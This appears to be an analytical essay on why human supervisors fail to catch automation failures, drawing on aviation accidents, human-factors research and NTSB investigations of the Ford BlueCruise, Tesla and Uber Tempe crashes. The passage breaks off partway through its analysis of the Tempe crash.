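# When Operators Fail to Respond to Automation Failures: Driving, Aviation and Process Control Compared

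## What the operator is left to do when automation fails

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it and stands ready to step in. A driver on a motorway supervises a car that keeps its own lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. An airline pilot sets an altitude on the autopilot and waits for the aircraft to level off. A technician in a chemical plant's control room watches temperatures on a screen while a computer opens and closes the cooling valves. All three are operators, the people responsible for supervising the automation. A response failure occurs when the automation fails and the operator does not notice, diagnose or correct the failure before harm follows.

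In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a study for NASA, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) described the supervisor's job as planning the work, programming the computer, monitoring it, intervening when it fails or meets something it cannot handle, and learning from the experience. They thought automation gives people a different job rather than removing them from the system. How much the job changes depends on the design. In *Final Report and Recommendations for Research on Human-Automation Interaction*, Sheridan, Corker and Nadler (2006) graded automation on an eight-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person entirely. At the fifth step, the operator has a limited time to veto an action. At the sixth, the computer acts and then always informs the operator, and at the seventh, it acts and informs the operator only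 if asked.

### Malfunctions, design limits and silent failures

In a malfunction, the automation does something its designers did not intend. Sheridan and Nadler describe a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that suddenly climbed 3,000 feet because defective software supplied wrong speed and acceleration data. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft went into a steep dive and a second climb before he regained control.

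A design limit is a situation that the automation was never designed to handle, so it fails without being broken. Sheridan and Nadler's clearest example comes from a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control where it was if any fault occurred in the plant. One day, a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, when the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Although every component worked as specified, the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

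That computer raised an alarm, but in a silent failure no alarm signals the malfunction or design limit. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its satellite-positioning antenna frayed. The autopilot switched without warning to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and tide. Although the broken cable was a malfunction, the designers had intended the autopilot to make this switch. The display showed the change only in a small piece of text.

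Automation can signal that it has disengaged, but sometimes too weakly for the operator to notice. Off the Florida coast, the crew of an Airbus A300 believed that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a set speed, was still working after it had disengaged, even though an indicator had changed from green to amber and a button light had gone out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the pilots had last set, and stalled. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found no malfunction and judged the display too passive to attract attention.

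Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) note in *When terminology hinders research* that drivers must take back control either because the car has reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for or because the system has malfunctioned. They also found that research has concentrated on takeover requests, in which the car signals to the driver to resume control within a limited time. A silent failure comes without a takeover request, so results from those experiments do not directly apply to it.

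### The steps of a response

An operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The accidents that Sheridan and Nadler collected include failures at every step.

In 1972, the whole crew of a Lockheed L-1011 flying over the Florida Everglades was busy with a faulty landing-gear light when someone accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed, and the aircraft descended slowly until it crashed in the swamp.

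At Nagoya in 1994, the pilots of another A300 noticed at once that the nose was rising but misread the cause. They had accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. One of them pushed the control column forward, which would have disconnected the autopilot in most aircraft and in this one's other modes. In go-around mode it did not, and the autopilot kept trimming the nose up against him until neither pilot could control the aircraft.

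Operators can make the wrong decision even when the automation works. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, an air traffic controller told a Tupolev crew to descend while their onboard collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

In the 1994 crash of an ATR-72 near Chicago, the pilots could not act effectively when the autopilot returned control to them. They could see ice on the wings but did not know that the autopilot was counteracting a growing tendency to roll right. When the autopilot could no longer correct the roll, it disengaged, as designed, and the aircraft corkscrewed to the right. The pilots were surprised and could not recover.

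How much any of this matters depends on the clock. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble that an operator could perceive to the last moment at which action would prevent harm. The time needed is what the operator takes to notice, diagnose and act. For takeover requests, Maggi and colleagues describe an international standard that splits the interval further. The total time budget runs from the request to the limit of the system. Take-over time ends with the driver's first real intervention, and intervention time covers the manoeuvre that deals with the hazard. Then:

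remaining action time = total time budget − (take-over time + intervention time)

A driver who needs six seconds to take over but has only four will not respond in time, and calling that driver inattentive does not explain the failure. Even a driver who has taken the wheel may control the car less well than usual for a while after the automation switches off.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The standard account of why operators do badly at this work comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which predates automated cars and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. The two remaining tasks are monitoring the automatic system, and taking over from it or calling someone more experienced.

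Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, which leaves open who will notice when an alarm stops working. Keeping a written log does not help much, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because plants install computers to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. Operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

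Taking over is harder still, partly because manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. An operator who was once expert may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are responsible. Knowledge of the plant also fades, and someone who has only been watching lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no such time to prepare, when, as she put it, the job calls for more skill and a lighter load than average.

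Automation can also hide a growing problem by correcting for it until correction is no longer possible. This happened with the ATR-72 and with a China Airlines 747 that lost power on its rightmost engine in 1985. The 747's autopilot turned the control wheel to hold the wings against the uneven thrust. The pilot had his hands off the controls and missed the wheel's position, which would have shown him the correction. The aircraft eventually rolled and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

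She thought the right remedy depended on the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator diagnoses the problem, a manual shutdown will do. For faster failures, responses practised repeatedly on a simulator may give the operator more time. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because the crew has to stabilise it and cannot switch it off.

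Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, and the half-hour figure should be applied with care outside the control room. A driver watches a moving road, where a lot happens, but seldom sees the automation fail. Her points about faded skill and the operator's missing picture of the process do not depend on that figure. They lead to her last irony, that the most successful automation, which people rarely have to correct, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

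### Overreliance and being out of the loop

Overreliance means using automation without monitoring it properly, or in situations it was not designed for. The NTSB found that the officers of the watch on the *Royal Majesty* trusted the automated position display and neglected lookouts and navigation aids that would have contradicted it.

Sheridan and Nadler point out that watching very reliable equipment usually gains a person nothing, and that other work competes for the same attention. They describe an experiment in which Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft up to eight minutes ahead. With the aid, controllers spotted conflicts sooner. In one scenario, though, the aid missed a conflict because its design gave it no data on a pilot's intention to change course, and it did not alert controllers to this limit. Controllers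 then reported the conflict very late or missed it. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than in the same scenario without the aid, a shift of attention that also produced the earlier detections.

Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" for a related condition, in which people who supervise a system instead of running it become less able to detect its errors and take over. The paper *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* lists reduced vigilance, poorer awareness of the situation and weakened motor skill among the effects of such work. A conscientious operator can be out of the loop without over-relying on automation, because watching a display does not give them the feel of the controls. A literature review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, calls the general pattern the "automation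 conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as the automation becomes more reliable.

### Complexity and coupling

Operators also differ in how much the surrounding system allows them to get wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, uses two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the potential for small failures to combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot readily understand. Coupling is how directly and quickly a disturbance in one part spreads to others. By his criteria, a system is tightly coupled when:

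- processing cannot wait;
- the steps must follow a fixed order;
- only one method reaches the goal;
- supplies, equipment and staff have little slack;
- buffers and backups exist only where designers deliberately put them;
- substitutes are limited, and also have to be designed in.

Complexity and tight coupling are independent. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision a month later. Perrow's chart, which does not include cars, puts nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, though they differ in how much slack they leave an operator.

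According to an Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with the speed of human thought. Tight coupling makes an intervention more likely to do harm, because the operator acts before understanding the problem.

Perrow concluded that serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, and that society should abandon or drastically redesign the most dangerous ones. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his two dimensions, complexity and coupling, but reject his fatalism. They argue that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. He is right that backups add complexity, but designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart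 that controllers can correct mistakes before anyone is in danger. Dulac and colleagues' position seems stronger, and it means engineers can design systems to give operators time to respond.

### What Sheridan and Nadler found in 38 failures

Sheridan and Nadler's review is a rough test of whether any of this recurs across fields. Its main text covers 38 events (the abstract gives 37), of which 20 involve aircraft, six other transport, five process control and seven other areas, including hospital equipment and a Florida ballot paper. It assigns each event to one or more of four causes: design, procedure, management and training.

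All four causes came up often. Twenty-nine of the 38 events were assigned more than one cause, and Three Mile Island was assigned all four. Sheridan and Nadler did not list operator error as a cause because they held that in almost every case the trouble was preventable and came from poor design of the human-machine system. These figures can't show how common each cause is, because the events were hand-picked, the causes are a matter of judgement, and a few cases, such as the Concorde crash in Paris, did not involve automation. The collection does support the conclusion that the same faults, especially hidden mode changes, occur in very different machines.

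### Who must watch and who must act in an automated car

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the official vocabulary for the division of labour in cars. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the September 2026 revision keeps this scale.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who must watch the road | Who must act if the automation cannot continue |
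|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver, without being asked |
| 3, conditional automation | Car, under set conditions | Car | Driver, after a takeover request |
| 4, high automation | Car, under set conditions | Car | Car |
| 5, full automation | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

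The levels describe how duties are divided between the driver and the car, and a higher level does not mean a better-performing system. Level 2 is the purest form of supervisory control, since the car steers and brakes while the driver has Bainbridge's two leftover tasks. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a request to intervene. An early version of SAE International's table defined this request as a notification that the driver should "promptly" begin or resume driving, without specifying a number of seconds. At Level 4 the car must reach a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, by itself.

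### A crash that was not a response failure

Automation can be on during a crash without having failed. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, Texas, reached a junction where it had to turn right. It went straight on and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as Level 2. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

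According to the woman's family, the driver told police that Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system, was engaged (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). A driver-assistance system was on, but the driver was controlling the speed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why he pressed the pedal, and nothing in its preliminary findings points to an automation failure that he should have caught.

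The distinction also affects the statistics. Shepardson reports that the US road-safety regulator has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes believed to involve driver assistance, with about two dozen deaths. The regulator is also investigating the Katy crash. The count covers crashes in which the automation may have been running, so each one needs its own timeline before anyone can call it a response failure.

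## Two fatal crashes with Ford BlueCruise in 2024

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing the drivers of both. Each Ford was in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Neither Ford driver was pressing the accelerator, unlike the driver in Katy, and neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reconstructs the last seconds of both crashes in enough detail to compare what each driver could have seen with what the driver and the car did.

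### How BlueCruise works

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with steering that keeps the car in the centre of its lane. The hands-free mode runs only on certain mapped motorways, at up to 80 mph. Another mode, which requires the driver's hands on the wheel, works on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this cutoff to avoid false alarms. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason disrupts surrounding traffic. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention the cutoff.

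Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that, according to the manual, works at any speed the car can reach. It brakes only when the combined camera and radar data give the highest of six levels of confidence that the object ahead is a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that level for a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car at night above 65 mph. Drivers can switch emergency braking off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, but neither driver in these crashes had done so.

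A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. When the driver looks away for five seconds without a break, the system shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. A driver who still does not look up gets a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But any glance at the windscreen of at least 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for a whole journey without hearing a chime.

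### San Antonio

The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70. It was 9:48 p.m., the road was dry and lit, and traffic was sparse. The driver, a 44-year-old man on his way home to Houston, was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The Honda was stopped in the same lane. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. That may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

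| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | The Ford alerts its driver to look at the road |
| 15 to 5 | A driver ahead changes lanes quickly to avoid the Honda (her estimates of the time vary) |
| 12 | The Honda comes into the Ford driver's line of sight, 1,300 feet away |
| 8 | The Ford alerts its driver again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looks at the road |
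| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | He looks at the road |

Because an alert requires at least five seconds of looking away, the driver's eyes must have been off the road from 13 seconds before impact, if not earlier. He was therefore looking elsewhere when the Honda came into view, and for about four seconds afterwards. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for one second in total. (One passage of the report gives 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to one.)

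During those five seconds the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. None of his glances at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, recommends for the design of in-car devices. Only the whole sequence of glances shows that he was not following the road. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly too high, since most of the looking away that set off the first alert happened before those 30 seconds, but it is a fair estimate for the last 35 to 40 seconds.

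Short glances may be enough when a driver expects hazards. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people recognised road hazards from less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards after brief viewing. A quiet motorway at night is much closer to the second condition.

The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had been paying attention to the road and did not recall any alerts. Officers at the scene saw no signs of intoxication, though Texas does not automatically require a toxicology test after a fatal crash.

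The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. He had owned the car since it was new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and appeared to understand what BlueCruise could not do. He received two alerts in 21 seconds and then took more long looks at the screen, which suggests that he was relying on the car to watch the road. But people also stare at navigation screens when they are steering for themselves, and the crash data cannot show whether he would have looked up sooner without BlueCruise.

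### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a broken-down Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out. The Ford, driven by a 23-year-old woman, approached at 71 to 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit.

A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped cars, and its driver then lost control and hit the barriers. Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors were tracking a moving vehicle, almost certainly the Genesis, which was already in the next lane and slightly beyond the Elantra. For about the next second they registered no vehicle at all. They detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet away, and gave it a confidence of 0, when emergency braking required 5. In the last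 0.2 seconds the system requested a collision warning, too late for any driver to use. A still from the forward camera shows the Elantra about 100 feet away one second before impact, but the software did not recognise it as a threat.

The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. Its camera had photographed her two seconds before impact with her eyes open, her forearms on the wheel and a dark rectangular object in her left hand. To test how the system would classify a driver looking at a phone in that position, NTSB investigators had a man in a parked Mach-E look at one held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits below the top of the wheel and cannot detect an object that blocks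 the driver's view above it.

The driver's phone use is still an inference. Records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash, but no call or text message at the time. Neither the police nor the NTSB managed to examine the phone itself, so they could not check whether she had an app open.

Her impairment is better documented. The NTSB used a hospital test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Another test found cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

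### How much time the drivers had

The length of the sight line overstates the time available, because a driver has to brake before reaching the stopped car. For its discussion of emergency braking, the NTSB assumed a deceleration of 1 g and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. With speed *v* and gravitational acceleration *g*, the stopping distance is then:

stopping distance = 0.2*v* + *v*² / 2*g*

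This gives the NTSB's figure of 146 feet from 62 mph. Applied to the two crashes, it gives the following.

| | San Antonio, 74.7 mph | Philadelphia, 71 mph | Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the stopped car | 1,300 feet | 524 feet | 524 feet |
| Travel time over that distance | 11.9 s | 5.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Distance needed to stop | 208 feet | 189 feet | 81 feet |
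| Last moment to brake, before impact | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Time available | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 6.7 s |

These are rough upper limits for a driver who stops by braking. A driver can see a car's lights at 1,300 feet without being able to tell that the car is stationary. The main clue is that the car looks larger as the driver approaches, which is hard to notice until it is fairly close. But steering into a free lane can still work when it is too late to brake to a stop, and the drivers ahead of both Fords avoided the stopped cars that way.

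Even allowing generously for the dark, the San Antonio driver had time to stop. His case was a response failure in which he never noticed the hazard. He looked at the road three times in the last five seconds before the crash, but only the first look, which lasted 0.4 seconds, came early enough for him to stop.

The Philadelphia crash is harder to judge. Speeding cut the time available by more than half. The Genesis also blocked the driver's view for part of the remaining 3.2 seconds, and the NTSB could not work out how much because the car's main recorder kept only two seconds of data. In a simulator study the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked up from something inside the car took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard. An attentive, sober driver at 71 mph might therefore have stopped or swerved in time, but with very little to spare. The NTSB formally found that the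 driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin an evasive manoeuvre, but in its analysis it says this only of an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit. At her actual speed, lack of time may have contributed to the crash, although she was responsible for that speed.

### Malfunction or design limit

Very little in either crash looks like a malfunction. The NTSB found no pre-crash mechanical defect in either Ford. Both cars were travelling above 65 mph, so the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles, as Ford intended. Emergency braking was on, but its detection confidence was too low to trigger it. The gaze timer reset when the San Antonio driver glanced up, as designed. In both cases BlueCruise had reached a design limit, and the failure was silent because the car kept steering smoothly towards the obstacle at a constant speed.

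The evidence for this is stronger in Philadelphia than in San Antonio, where the car's main BlueCruise recorder stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the recording, but police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. Without the recording, nobody can tell whether the sensors detected the Honda and dismissed it or never detected it. The NTSB therefore says only that the conditions were "likely" beyond the system's capabilities. The recording failure is the only apparent malfunction in the two cases, and it hindered the investigation but didn't affect the driving.

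A design limit can still be a poor design choice. Ford let the hands-free mode run at up to 80 mph, although above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for a stationary car. An owner would not have learned this from the manual, which gives no upper speed for emergency braking with vehicles ahead, though it warns of poorer performance at night. Published test results would not have helped either. The Mach-E had done well in emergency braking tests, but the US government's test with a stationary car went up to only 25 mph, and the comparable European test to about 50 mph.

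The limit is also likely to change. From September 2029, a US safety standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes will have to activate, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. At 45 mph, a Ford that met this standard would have stopped before hitting the Elantra. The NTSB calculated that braking from 146 feet away in the San Antonio crash would have cut the impact speed from 74 to about 39 mph. According to one study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

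### How far drink explains Philadelphia

A driver with twice the legal limit of alcohol in her blood could have hit the Elantra in a car with no automation. From 2020 to 2023, about 30% of US road deaths occurred in crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Ford pointed to the driver's impairment in its response to the findings, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that she told a state trooper she may have passed out. The NTSB does not mention this, and the photograph of her upright with her eyes open two seconds before impact suggests she was conscious.

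Alcohol is probably enough to explain why the driver did not react, but not why the car held 72 mph through roadworks without braking or why the monitoring system rated her attentive. Ford had designed that system to detect distraction, not impairment or drowsiness. The driver in the San Antonio crash had no apparent impairment and failed in much the same way.

The NTSB lists impairment, disengagement and speeding as factors that may have interacted, but does not rank them. Its evidence of overreliance is weaker here than in San Antonio. It infers that the driver held the phone at the top of the wheel to avoid alerts, but people also hold phones there because it is comfortable. It states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, although it said earlier that it could not determine how well this driver knew BlueCruise.

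### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB gave the probable cause in San Antonio as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction stemming from overreliance. The contributing factors were the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse. The contributing factors were her speed and the way Ford had integrated its speed control with BlueCruise.

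That last criticism concerns an optional form of cruise control that detects speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to them. BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. In the 45 mph zone, its ceiling would have been 65 mph. The Ford was doing 72, so the NTSB concluded that the feature must have been off. This assumes that the camera had detected the roadworks signs. The car's stored map still gave the limit as 55, which would have put the ceiling at 75. None of the car's recorders logs whether the feature is on, so it cannot be determined whether it was in use.

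The investigation led to six new recommendations:

- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering their maximum speeds and the safety features that must run alongside them.
- NHTSA should require Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of serious crashes.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record what the automation was doing.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and gives earlier alerts.
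- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and allow less speeding.

The second of these came from the discovery of how Ford had learned about the crashes. Manufacturers must report such crashes to NHTSA, but only once they know of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

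Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, already scores monitoring systems against something close to the fourth. For a top rating, it expects an alert after three seconds of looking away, or after glances away that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A three-second limit would have alerted the San Antonio driver at least 10 seconds before impact instead of eight, and his later glances at the road would not have cleared the accumulated total. It is unclear whether he would have responded, as he had already had two alerts.

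The NTSB (2026), which can only make recommendations, wrote to both agencies and to Ford on April 14, asking for replies within 90 days. A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, according to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The first statement is consistent with the findings, but it concerns only malfunctions, whereas the NTSB criticized equipment that worked as Ford had designed it.

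Ford has also said that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. But keeping drivers attentive is the main difficulty, and Ford had reason to know it. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 in which some test drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford said it had improved the displays and messages before launch. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026. That total would be more informative with a reliable count of crashes and a comparison with similar cars driven by hand on the same roads.

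NHTSA has been conducting its own inquiry since April 2024 into whether BlueCruise has a safety defect. In January 2025, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford’s BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* (Hope, 2025) describes this stage as essentially one step short of a recall. In a letter to Ford that June, NHTSA (2025) cited four frontal collisions, two of them fatal.

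### What had changed since Williston and Mountain View

As in the two Ford crashes, the NTSB included inattention stemming from overreliance in the probable cause of two earlier crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The NTSB's first fatal Level 2 case was a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla struck a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla hit a crash barrier while its driver was playing a game on his phone.

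After Williston, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to stop drivers from using Level 2 systems on unsuitable roads and to find a better test of attention than pressure on the steering wheel. Ford did not yet sell such a system and was not among the six, but BlueCruise's hands-free mode had both safeguards. It ran only on approved motorways, and a camera tracked the driver's eyes. Yet both crashes happened on approved motorways, one of them in roadworks where the system was not restricted, and in both the camera's software classified the driver as attentive.

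Regulation had moved more slowly. In 2017, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to define and require the data investigators need after such crashes. In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop standards for driver monitoring. The NTSB closed the data requests in 2026, recording the agencies' response as unacceptable. It also gave up on SAE International, which had not replied, and asked NHTSA alone to require better monitoring.

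## Paid safety staff: the Uber test car in Tempe and Waymo's remote assistants

The drivers of the two Fords were private motorists, whereas a company that tests or runs automated cars can hire and train its own supervisors and check their work. Uber had hired and trained the operator of a test car in Tempe, Arizona, but she was looking down as a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, and the company pays remote staff to answer questions the cars send. Those staff do not have to watch the road for hours, but they can still answer wrongly or too late.

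### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road with a 45 mph limit, where there was no crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber was aiming for the equivalent of Level 4 automation, but during testing the operator had the duties of a Level 2 driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence of events.

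| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
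| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
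| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software used an object's past positions to predict its path only while the object's label stayed the same. After each change, it discarded those positions and assumed that unknown objects would stay put and that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lane. It could have predicted that the woman would cross the road away from a crossing only if it had kept identifying her as a pedestrian, and it never identified her as one. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, and it placed none of them in the car's path until the last 1.5 seconds before impact.

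Uber had also limited the software's braking to 0.71 g and restricted how abruptly it could start. When avoiding a collision would require exceeding those limits, the software waited one second before acting, so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits, and never just to soften an impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently.

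The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have served as a backup, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the factory system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

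Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car had reached a design limit, and the system gave no alert until too late for anyone to respond.

### Whether the operator had time

The NTSB found that the operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the software first detected her. The car was then finishing a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. An attentive driver might therefore not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, would have stopped the car in time.

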